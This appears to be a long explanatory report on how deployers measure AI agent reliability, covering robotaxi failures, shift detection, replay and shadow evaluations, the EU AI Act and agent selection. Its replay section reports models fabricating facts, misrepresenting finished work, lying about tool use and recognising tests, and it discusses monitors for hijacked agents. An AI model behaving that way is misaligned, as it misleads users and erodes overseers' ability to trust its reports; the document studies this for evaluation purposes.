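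San Francisco flooded on 18 November 2026. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*, incident registry entry). Several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). On Oak Street, one car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Waymo paused its Bay Area service at about 11 am.

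Stopping in front of the water was better than driving into it, but it doesn't show that Waymo had fixed the defect. The recall concerned faster roads, and a car on a city street like Oak Street might have stopped even before the recall.

Before the next storm, Waymo announced on Sunday 22 November that it would pause its Bay Area service from 4 am the next day, citing forecasts of severe rain and very high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). City officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel. A pause prevents both silent failures and stationary cars, but it reduces coverage to zero, even on streets that never flood. It also depends on a forecast, which a city may have for a storm but not for a substation fire.

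### Where a car can safely stop

A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that a vehicle reaches to lower the risk of a crash when it can't or shouldn't finish its trip. The term comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE that defines levels of driving automation. A level 4 system must be able to reach this state without a person's help, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over.

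Smith has argued for years that the standard should set a minimum for how safe this state must be. He would class a car as level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while waiting for remote help. If it just pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver wouldn't, he thinks it is arguably better classed as level 3. On that view, some of the cars at San Francisco's dark lights may not have met the standard's requirement for a car with nobody at the wheel.

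Whether a stop is safe depends partly on how long it lasts and where the car stops. Any careful driver would stop for a few seconds at a dark light, but a car that stays there for ten minutes blocks the junction. A car that parks on high ground is out of danger, but the one in Atlanta stopped in the water. During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, which moved many of them out of the way.

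Other drivers can get around one stopped car, but several can block a road, and the harm then grows faster than the number of cars. Testing whether a single car stops properly at a dark light can't measure this risk. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when thousands of robotaxis might stop at once. San Francisco's agencies have the same worry about evacuation routes and post-earthquake fires.

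Waymo can tell how many of its cars are about to stop, which a single car can't detect. Koopman said that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. An earlier suspension would probably have left fewer cars waiting at intersections, but it would also have taken away rides on an evening when some train stations were closed. At noon, Waymo could not have known that requests would surge at five.

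Smith added that if all wireless communication had failed, the cars could not have received any remote help. According to Waymo's filing, cars wait until staff answer their requests. A time limit on waiting would help only if the car could then do something safe without staff, and it had sent the request because it could not determine whether to move. If the car received notice of slow replies before reaching the intersection, it could take another street or park.

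## Checking the inputs an agent meets in production

A sudden rise in dark traffic lights is a distribution shift, and a company could in principle detect it by comparing the day's inputs with those of ordinary days. Methods for this predate language-model agents. *Failing Loudly*, a 2018 paper by Rabanser and colleagues on silent failure in learned models, compares many of these methods on image classifiers, and recent work adapts them to text and to agents' actions. A deployer also needs to know how often the agent fails on the inputs it now receives, which requires different methods.

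### Detecting a shift in images

The approach in *Failing Loudly* has three steps:

1. Represent each input by a few numbers. Even a small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, too many to compare one by one.
2. Use a statistical test to compare those numbers in a sample of old inputs and a sample of new ones.
3. If the samples differ, have people label the new inputs that look least like the old ones, then check whether the system handles them correctly.

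For the second step, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two samples of a single number. Let F(z) be the share of a sample with a value of z or less. The test uses the largest gap between the two samples' shares at any value of z:

D = max |F_test(z) − F_production(z)|

Suppose a shop compares the lengths of 100 test messages and 100 production messages. The gap is largest at 50 words, since 80% of the test messages are that length or shorter, compared with 58% of the production messages, so D = 0.22. If both samples came from the same distribution, D would exceed about 0.19 less than 5% of the time, so the shop has evidence of a shift.

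A compact representation usually contains several numbers, and each needs its own test. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with ten tests, at least one must be significant at the 0.5% level to count as evidence of a shift. That requires a gap of more than about 0.245, so the shop's gap of 0.22 no longer qualifies.

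Rabanser and colleagues ran their main experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of object. They altered the new images, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing images of one class. Each method then had to detect the change using 10 to 10,000 new images.

The best method overall used an existing classifier. It represented each image compactly by the classifier's ten output probabilities, one per class, then ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each class's probabilities with the Bonferroni correction. The table shows how often the method detected a shift.

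| Type of shift | 20 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 28% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Large changes | 54% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Small changes | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| One class reduced or removed | 0% | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Only 10% of images altered | 15% | 25% | 54% | 66% |

Reducing or removing one class is a label shift, as is the rise in refund requests after the faulty kettles. The method usually missed the reduced or missing class even with 1,000 images, so a small business might not receive enough messages to detect a similar shift before it ends. When only a tenth of the inputs are unusual, Rabanser and colleagues suggest looking for individual outliers instead of comparing whole samples.

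With enough data, the test also detects harmless shifts. It detected a difference between MNIST's training and test images, which researchers normally treat as samples from one distribution. Many of the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. In another dataset, the old photographs showed objects from one side and the new ones from the other. The test detected the shift, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new photographs.

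The third step is meant to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and used it to find the new inputs that looked least like the old. If the original system does badly on those, the shift is probably harmful. This required labelling only a hundredth to a thousandth of the sample, so a person might have to check between 10 and 100 of 10,000 production inputs.

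Any compact representation discards information, so a test based on one can miss a shift in what was discarded. For example, a test based on the CoinRun agent's internal state would probably not have shown that the coin had moved. A concept shift, such as a new return period, may not change the inputs at all.

### Text and agent traces

Most language-model agents don't sort their inputs into ten classes, so they have no ready-made list of ten probabilities to compare. Newer methods often use embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar content usually have similar embeddings.

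*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a monitor for language models that choose between given options. The monitor measures how far each new input's embedding is from the nearest ones in a pool of familiar inputs. It also compares the model's last 50 decisions with its usual mix of decisions, an idea closely related to the best method in *Failing Loudly*. A monitor that runs continuously has many chances to raise a false alarm. A daily test at the 5% level would raise about 18 a year even with no shift. *SHIFT-JEV* therefore sets each alarm level by simulation, so that at most 5% of streams without a shift ever trigger it.

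Another way to compare two sets of texts is by their nearest neighbours. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) pools the two sets and counts how many reference texts have another reference text as their nearest neighbour. With 100 texts in each set and no shift, the expected count is 100 × 99/199, or about 50. A count of 90 would mean that the two sets form mostly separate clusters. In tests on artificial data, machine-written text and hallucinations, the method did about as well as established ones.

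A large difference between samples can do little harm. In Seegmiller and Preum's study of WildChat, pairs of random samples had an average similarity score of 0.96, compared with 0.54 for different periods and 0.61 for different groups of users. The shift over time was therefore slightly larger, but models trained on an earlier period lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%, while models trained on another user group lost about 87% and won 2%. A deployer who ranked the two shifts by similarity score would have prioritized the less harmful one, so the labelling step matters for text too.

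An agent's inputs also include tool results, and the same request can lead to different sequences of actions. *Recursive Governance* (2026) argues that testing for drift in an agent's outputs is therefore necessary but not enough. It proposes also tracking embeddings of the reasoning the agent writes before each action. A large, lasting change in these embeddings calls for a review, although stable embeddings don't show that the reasoning is correct.

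A detector can miss unfamiliar behavior because of how it summarizes an agent's run. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) compares two kinds of summary. One counts how often the agent called each tool that appeared in the detector's training data. If the agent uses only new tools, every count is zero, and the summary contains nothing about what the agent did. The other uses ten features that don't depend on tool names, such as the length of the run and the share of calls that write data. A deployer could also have the harness raise an alert whenever an agent calls a tool absent from its tests, which requires no statistics.

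Some monitors check each action before the agent takes it. The one in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) compares a coding agent's planned step with patterns of drifting behaviour. It uses fixed algorithms because an LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same run, which would add to the agent's own unpredictability.

These methods are unlikely to catch a revenue table with half its rows missing, because faulty data often looks normal. They also can't detect a change in the model when its inputs stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap test for such changes, which repeatedly samples the probabilities a model gives to the first word fragment of its reply. Its developers monitored hundreds of commercial endpoints and observed dozens of unexplained changes. A deployer who rents a model through an API may therefore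 be relying on tests of a slightly different model.

### Why the mix of inputs matters

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim means little unless it specifies the operating conditions, including the expected distribution of inputs. They add that the evidence for the claim is no longer valid once the model, its data or its tools change. A change in the mix of inputs can also make a test result obsolete, even if the agent stays the same.

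Suppose an agent makes silent errors on 3% of familiar inputs and 40% of unfamiliar ones, meaning inputs unlike those in its training. If w is the share of unfamiliar inputs, its overall rate of silent errors is

(1 − w) × 3% + w × 40%

Suppose an agent makes silent errors on 3% of familiar inputs and 40% of unfamiliar ones. If 2% of test inputs are unfamiliar, its overall silent error rate in the test is 0.98 × 3% + 0.02 × 40% = 3.74%. If 15% of production inputs are unfamiliar, the rate in production is 0.85 × 3% + 0.15 × 40% = 8.55%. The rate more than doubles because unfamiliar inputs are more common in production, even though the agent performs the same on each kind of input.

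A deployer who knows the production mix can correct the prediction by reweighting the test results, but the corrected figure may be very uncertain. If 2% of a 1,000-input test set is unfamiliar, the set contains only 20 unfamiliar inputs. If the agent failed on 8 of those 20, its true failure rate on unfamiliar inputs could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%, which puts the production rate between about 5% and 12%. If it failed on 80 of 200 instead, the production range would narrow to between about 7.5% and 9.6%. A deployer therefore benefits from testing far more unfamiliar inputs than their share of production would suggest, then weighting the results.

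A deployer can sort production requests by type, using features such as language, task, attachments and the tools needed. The logs show how common each type is. People then check the outcomes of a fixed number of requests of each type against an independent record. The table shows invented results for the shop's customer-service agent.

| Type of request | Share of production | Silent failures in 100 checked | Contribution to overall rate |
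|---|---|---|---|
| Typed delivery question | 70% | 2 | 1.4 points |
| Typed refund request | 20% | 5 | 1.0 points |
| Photographed receipt | 8% | 20 | 1.6 points |
| Message in Portuguese | 2% | 30 | 0.6 points |

The overall rate of silent failure is 4.6%. Dividing the 57 failures by the 400 checks would give 14%, about three times too high. A plain random sample of 400 would avoid that error but would include only about eight messages in Portuguese. Photographed receipts make up 8% of requests but cause about a third of the silent failures, so the shop might send these receipts to a person until the agent improves.

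The calculation assumes that each type's failure rate stays the same. If photographed receipts start to include handwritten ones, the 20% may no longer hold. The shop should also check some requests chosen at random from all those it receives, since a list of types can't include those nobody has thought of. Scores that rank agents by reliability have the same weakness, because they usually reflect the benchmark's mix of inputs rather than the deployer's.

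### What a sample without failures proves

If a deployer checks n runs and finds no silent failures, the true rate may still be above zero. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The largest p consistent with this result at 95% confidence is the one for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives an upper limit on the failure rate, p, of approximately −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, where n is the number of runs without a failure. After 300 such runs, the failure rate is probably below 1%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000.

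The runs have to be independent. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights during the San Francisco power cut, but all on one day in one city. Those crossings provide much less evidence about power cuts in general than 7,000 crossings spread over many power cuts would. 300 requests from one customer who always uses the same template may give a deployer little more information than a few requests would.

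The person or program checking the runs must also recognize failures. If reviewers notice only half of the silent failures, the limit doubles to about 6/n. LLM judges could raise the limit much further because they often accept an agent's claim of success.

An upper limit on an agent's failure rate, estimated from tests, applies only to the mix of inputs tested. Suppose an agent passes 1,000 tests without a failure, which puts its failure rate on that mix below 0.3%. If only 20 of the tests used unfamiliar inputs, its failure rate on unfamiliar inputs could still be 14%. If 15% of production inputs are unfamiliar, they alone could cause silent failures in about 2% of all runs, seven times the limit from the tests.

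### Replaying past traffic through a new model

One way to get the right mix of inputs is to test a new model on requests that users have already sent. *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, a December 2025 blog post by Williams, Raymond and Carroll of OpenAI, describes production evaluations of this kind. OpenAI tried the approach in March 2026 before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to that model's system card.

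Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in full in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of recent conversations, remove the old model's last reply from each, and have the new model write a replacement. An automated audit searches the replacements for new kinds of misbehaviour. Another model then counts how often each known kind occurs, and these counts are used to forecast the new model's rates after release. Once the model is released, the same procedure measures the actual rates.

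OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Its forecasts of how often these occurred had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

The forecasts were most useful when a rate changed a lot. The rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was correct in 7. But many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and on average replay was no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

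Several of the 20 categories are silent failures. The table shows their rates per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues finalized the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before they looked at its actual rates.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Misrepresenting whether work is complete | 256 | 281 | 259 |
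| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 2 | 35 |

Replay correctly predicted that false statements about tools would triple. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose. The largest error, a factor of 21, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a web search. This behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before that model's release.

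The "actual" rates also come from a model, GPT-5 Thinking, which labelled the replies before and after release. Neither the forecast nor the "actual" rates include failures that this model can't recognize, so an accurate forecast doesn't show that the true rate is low.

Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic through GPT-5.4 to find the source of the errors. A perfect replay would have reproduced the actual rates, but the replayed rates often differed greatly from them, probably because the replies were generated with different software from that used in production. Without this problem, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked between releases therefore caused less error than these technical differences, which OpenAI has since addressed. That is encouraging for routine updates, but a release that adds new abilities could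 change users' requests much more.

Models can often recognize tests and may then behave differently. Replay also reduced this problem. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation was a test, it answered yes for 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of those from the traditional tests.

A deployer with less traffic than OpenAI can also use the method. A shop considering a new model could replay 1,000 past conversations and have its staff check the replies. This would be enough to detect a failure rate of a few percent, but not one of a few in 100,000.

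### Replaying the work of agents

Replay is harder when the agent uses tools. If a new agent repeats an old task on live systems, it could send a second refund or delete data, so the test could cause the harm it is meant to predict. Without access to those systems, the agent can't do the task.

Williams and colleagues addressed this with a second language model that simulates the tools' responses. They tested it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator had access to four sources of information:

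- the original session, including the results of its tool calls
- a copy of the code as it was at the time
- a database of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services

They then gave another model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked which was real. It picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this information and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four sources. Guessing would give about 50%, so with all four sources the simulated sessions were hard for that model to distinguish from real ones. A simulator could still omit a fault that matters, such as an API that ignores a filter, if the fault never occurred in the recorded sessions.

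An agent's actions also affect its later inputs, and replay captures this effect only in part. Suppose the old agent assumed a delivery address in its second message and the customer corrected it in the third. If the replay starts after the correction, it can't show whether the new agent would have made the same mistake or asked for the address. Williams and colleagues replayed only one reply per conversation, and found no meaningful improvement from using more turns in preliminary experiments. But they studied chat, where early replies probably matter less than an agent's early actions do.

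Effects that build up over weeks are even harder to simulate. If a new agent grants refunds more readily, more customers may ask for them, which would change the mix of requests it receives. In a fleet, one agent's actions also become another's inputs, as when stationary Waymos blocked each other.

### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, each live request goes to both the current agent and a candidate replacement, but only the current agent's replies and actions take effect. The candidate can read live data and receives today's requests, including those about an outage that began an hour ago, so its inputs are more up to date than those in a replay of last month's traffic.

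The harness has to block every action that would change something. If the candidate tries to cancel an order, the harness can return a simulated confirmation, but the order stays in the real database. If the candidate looks up the order later, it will still appear active unless the harness simulates that result too. Shadow runs therefore work best for agents that mainly read data, or for the part of a task before the first change. They also can't show how customers would react to the candidate's replies, because no customer receives them.

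A shadow run can help reviewers choose what to check. Suppose the two agents reach different outcomes on 80 of 1,000 requests. In most of those cases at least one of them is probably wrong, so reviewers can find many errors by checking just those 80. This misses errors that both agents make, which are likely if they use similar models and the same faulty tool, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the other 920. If they find no errors in a sample of 300, the rate of shared errors is probably below 1%.

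### Privacy and events that have not happened yet

Production inputs often contain personal information, which limits what a deployer can keep and reuse. OpenAI automatically removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. The main study also left out temporary chats, business customers, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so its rates apply only to the remaining traffic. Unusual inputs may well be more common in attached files, in which case the forecasts could be too optimistic for users who attach files.

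Researchers outside a company usually can't see its logs. Williams and colleagues tested whether the public WildChat conversations could substitute for them. Estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. OpenAI noted in a companion post that people who agreed to share their chats publicly may have avoided sensitive subjects, and that AI use has changed since 2024. For a first estimate, public data still seems much better than no data.

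Past traffic also can't contain events that haven't happened yet, such as the first widespread power cut, a newly connected tool or a change in the law. It may not contain rare events either. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of 1 million. They assumed that their audit would reliably find any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, and allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could rule out only those more common than about 1 in 35,000. The 3/n rule would give a limit of about 1 in 230,000, but only if the audit could recognize a new kind of failure from a single example.

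Deployers can write tests for events they can imagine, such as an outage that makes every customer ask the same question at once. Fault injection, for example, tests how an agent handles broken tools. These tests can show what the agent would do, but nobody knows how often the events will occur, so deployers can't include the results in a weighted average with much confidence. It is better to report the results separately, along with how much damage a failure would do.

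### The EU's rule on input data

The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit scoring, to do some checking of inputs. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must ensure that input data is "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, to the extent that they control that data. They must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

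Article 26 doesn't specify how to measure whether data is representative. The phrase about control probably matters a lot for agents. A company that uses an agent to screen job applications decides which files and databases the agent can read, but not what applicants write. It could be responsible for connecting an outdated list of qualifications, but an unusual CV would fall outside this particular duty. The duty to monitor applies in both cases, and the company could use the logs to compare the mix of inputs in production with the mix in testing.

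These duties don't apply yet. An amending EU regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

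## Choosing which agent to deploy

A deployer that knows roughly how often each candidate agent fails loudly and silently still has to pick one and decide how much freedom to give it. It can't choose on success rates alone, because the agent that completes more tasks may also make more silent errors. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured several things that success rates leave out. Their scores help deployers compare agents, but the right choice also depends on the consequences of errors and handovers.

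### What the Princeton study measured

Rabanser and colleagues took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve metrics for them:

- Consistency is how similar an agent's results, actions and costs are when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is how much of its success rate an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or a user rephrases a request.
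- Predictability covers the calibration and discrimination of the agent's confidence.
- Safety is how often an agent breaks rules, and how much harm results when it does.

Predictability bears most directly on silent failure, because an agent that can't predict which tasks it will fail can't hand over the right ones. Consistency matters because, if an agent always fails on the same tasks, the deployer can find those tasks in testing and give them to someone else. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in all or none of five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04.

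The safety metrics can reveal problems in tasks that succeed. In one of the study's examples, an airline's agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller knows the booking reference. The customer is satisfied, and nobody notices that a stranger with the reference could also have changed the booking.

None of the twelve metrics measures how often an agent fails silently. Fault robustness, for example, is the success rate with broken tools divided by the success rate with working ones. An agent that reports a broken tool gets the same score as one that invents the missing data, so a deployer has to count silent failures separately.

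Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, consists of questions that require web browsing, reading files or running code, each with one short answer. They used 165 of these questions. The second was the airline part of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

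Each agent did every task five times under normal conditions. It also received five rephrasings of each task, some with typos and abbreviations, and worked with renamed data fields and altered date formats. In other runs, the software injected a fault into each tool call with a probability of 20%. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Rabanser and colleagues relied on these ratings because people who use a model through an API usually can't see its internal activations.

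### Better calibration, but not better discrimination

Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but the overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only a little. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, the newest models improved slightly on tau-bench, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

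The rise is small partly because robustness, which makes up a third of the score, was already high for weak models and had little room to improve. Averaged over both benchmarks, the least accurate model had an accuracy of 16.7% and a robustness score of 0.92.

Changes in the separate metrics are more useful to a deployer. Calibration clearly improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved somewhat on tau-bench but not on GAIA. On GAIA it ranged from 0.57 to 0.80, and some of the newest models did worse than older ones. One of the two models that reached 0.80 got only 33.2% of the questions right. The table takes GAIA results for five models from two of the tracker's pages, Princeton's *Provider* for Google and Princeton's *Benchmark* for GPT-5.5.

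| Model | Released | Right | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.21 | 0.57 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash has a much lower calibration error than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its confidence is a worse guide to which answers are right. An agent that claimed 100% confidence on every question and got 79.2% right would have a calibration error of 0.21, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash's in the table. The improvement therefore probably comes from higher accuracy, not better confidence estimates.

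Good calibration with poor discrimination does little to help a reviewer find errors. Suppose an agent gets 800 of 1,000 tasks right and states 80% confidence on every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer with time to check 200 results has no basis for choosing which ones, and will find about 40 of the 200 errors. A second agent also gets 800 right, but states 95% confidence on 600 tasks and 57.5% on the other 400, and both figures are accurate. Its discrimination is 0.78. A reviewer who checks 200 results from the low-confidence group will find about 85 errors, more than twice as many.

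On tau-bench, most models were like the first agent, in that setting aside the tasks on which they were least confident raised their accuracy no more than setting aside random tasks would have. Rabanser and colleagues found a modest benefit only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that model a discrimination score of 0.72. This looks better than chance, but the model's success rate was 79.5%, so the score depends on failures in only a few of the 26 tasks.

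### Why the fault scores were so high

In the Princeton test on GAIA, 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their normal success rate when the software injected faults. That test was much milder than the fault-injection tests by Kaynar and colleagues, in which agents got fewer than half of the tasks right.

The software around the agent usually repaired a fault before it reached the agent. It retried each broken call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success, so a fault remained after all three retries 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). Only 20% of calls had a fault initially, so about 2.1% of calls returned one to the agent. A run with ten tool calls would have at least one of these lasting faults about 19% of the time. Kaynar and colleagues instead broke a chosen call in every faulted run, and most of their faults persisted when the agent retried.

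The faults were also mostly visible. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network failures made up 90% of them, and agents usually recognize an explicit error as a problem. Incomplete data, which most often led to fabrication in Kaynar and colleagues' test, made up 5%, so it reached the agent in about one call in 1,000.

The two results are compatible. Agents cope well with brief, visible faults when the harness retries, but they cope much worse with lasting or silent ones. A fault robustness score of 1.00 therefore does not mean that an agent is protected against faulty data. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the faults and format changes they tested cover only part of what agents encounter in use.

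Rephrasing requests lowered success rates more. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69% of its normal success rate on rephrased GAIA questions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88%. Such rephrasings are OOD relative to a test set with one wording per request, so a deployer should include several wordings, preferably from real users.

### Whether greater capability makes reliability scores unnecessary

One agent may fail on a group of tasks that the deployer can identify, while another with the same success rate fails on different tasks each time. One objection to the study by Rabanser and colleagues is that a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable. They accept this for a perfect agent, which is always consistent and can claim 100% confidence without being wrong, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

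Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate in *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, that accuracy alone would be enough for high-stakes autonomous work only if it reached 99.9% to 99.999%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there, but admit they could be wrong. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach a perfect reliability score in about three years, but the three researchers expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

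Evidence from newer models mostly supports their reply. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the ten models that Dip and colleagues tested with faulty APIs, reported wrong counts most often when it had no guard. Leading models also still differ greatly in how often they guess. But the objection is partly right, because harm to users depends on the number of silent errors, which higher accuracy directly reduces. An agent that gets 99% of tasks right and reports none of its failures makes 10 silent errors per 1,000 tasks, while one that gets 85% right and reports most of its failures may still make 20.

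### A choice between two agents

Two hypothetical agents, A and B, each receive 1,000 tasks. A completes 940 correctly and fails silently on 60. B completes 850 correctly, hands 130 over to a person and fails silently on 20. B completes 90 fewer tasks correctly than A but fails silently on 40 fewer.

Let c be the average cost of a silent error and h the cost of a handover. If the two agents cost the same to run and the person always gets the task right, then

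cost of A = 60c

cost of B = 20c + 130h

B is cheaper when 40c > 130h, or c > 3.25h. If a handover costs $5, B is cheaper once a silent error costs more than $16.25. The break-even is $6.50 if a handover costs $2, and $65 if it costs $20. A company that drafts product descriptions, where a mistake might cost a few dollars to fix, should probably choose A. If the agent issues refunds averaging $60, B is the better choice.

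The people who take over tasks from B also make mistakes. If they get 10% of those tasks wrong without anyone noticing, B's total rises from 20 silent errors to 33, and the break-even point rises from $16.25 to about $24. If they get more than 31% wrong without anyone noticing, B leads to more silent errors than A, and its handovers are never worth the cost.

B's 13% rate of handovers may be high for some uses. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), a simulation of teams that combine people and agents, uses rates of 1% to 3%, based on records of real agents at work. Even a low rate adds up if it applies to each decision rather than each task. An agent that makes ten decisions about an insurance claim and asks a person about 2% of them will interrupt someone in about 18% of claims. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) therefore calculates cost per case. It counts how often an agent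 reaches each kind of decision, adds the extra cost of each decision that goes to a person, and adds a penalty for each error the agent makes alone.

The deployer can often change how readily an agent hands over tasks, and the right confidence threshold for acting alone is again 1 − h/c. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) describes a way to measure the threshold an agent uses. The tester gives the agent groups of tasks with different success rates and finds the success rate at which it hands over half of them. If an error is 20 times as bad as a handover, this rate should be 95%. An agent that hands over half its tasks only when its success rate falls to 70% takes too many risks for this deployment.

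### How many people are available

In practice, a company hires people to take handovers and pays them by the day, so the cost per handover isn't fixed at $5. At 10 minutes per handover, someone who spends six hours a day on handovers can complete 36. A company with 1,000 tasks a day would need four people for B's 130 handovers. If each person costs $240 a day, the company pays $960 a day to avoid 40 silent errors, which raises the break-even point from $16.25 to $24 per silent error.

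With only two people, the company can complete 72 of the 130 daily handovers, and the other 58 join a queue that grows every day. Waymo's staff had the same problem during the San Francisco power cut. The company could tell B to hand over only the 72 tasks on which it is least confident and attempt the other 58 itself. If B would get 40 of the 130 wrong by itself, the number of added silent errors depends on its discrimination, which is how well its confidence scores separate the tasks it would get right from those it would get wrong. With useless scores, about 18 of the 40 errors would be among the 58 tasks B attempts, and its silent errors would rise from 20 to 38. With good scores, perhaps only 5 would be among them, and its silent errors would rise to 25.

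People also become less reliable when they receive too many requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose accuracy falls as requests accumulate, so a guard that sends more actions for review makes each review less accurate. The best threshold for sending an action to review therefore depends on how many requests the reviewer has already handled. If a company sets the threshold on a quiet day, its staff may approve almost anything once requests increase.

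### More unfamiliar inputs

The comparison can also change with the mix of inputs, so the deployer should weight test results by the production mix. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 tasks in the original comparison are unlike those in either agent's tests. On the 900 familiar tasks, A makes silent errors on 3% of them and B on 1%, and B hands over 8%. On the unfamiliar tasks, A makes silent errors on 33% and B on 11%, and B hands over 58%. These rates give the original totals. The table shows the results if unfamiliar tasks rise from 10% to 30% of the mix.

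| Tasks | A's silent errors | B's silent errors | B's handovers | Break-even cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% unfamiliar | 60 | 20 | 130 | $16.25 |
| 30% unfamiliar | 120 | 40 | 230 | $14.38 |
| 30% unfamiliar, and B doesn't notice | 120 | 106 | 80 | $28.57 |

If B recognizes the new inputs, the choice between the agents hardly changes, but the company needs seven people instead of four to take the handovers. The last row covers the case where B treats unfamiliar tasks like familiar ones, hands over only 8% of them and fails silently as often as A, so that its advantage almost disappears. The CoinRun agent behaved this way when it ignored the moved coin, and a test set without such inputs would not reveal the problem.

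### What an average cost hides

An average error cost can be misleading when a few errors cost far more than the rest. Suppose nearly every silent error costs $10, but one in 6,000 deletes important records and costs $200,000. A would cause such a loss once in 100,000 tasks on average, and B once in 300,000. With handovers at $5, and leaving these losses out, A costs $600 per 1,000 tasks and B costs $850. Including them, A costs $2,600 and B about $1,520.

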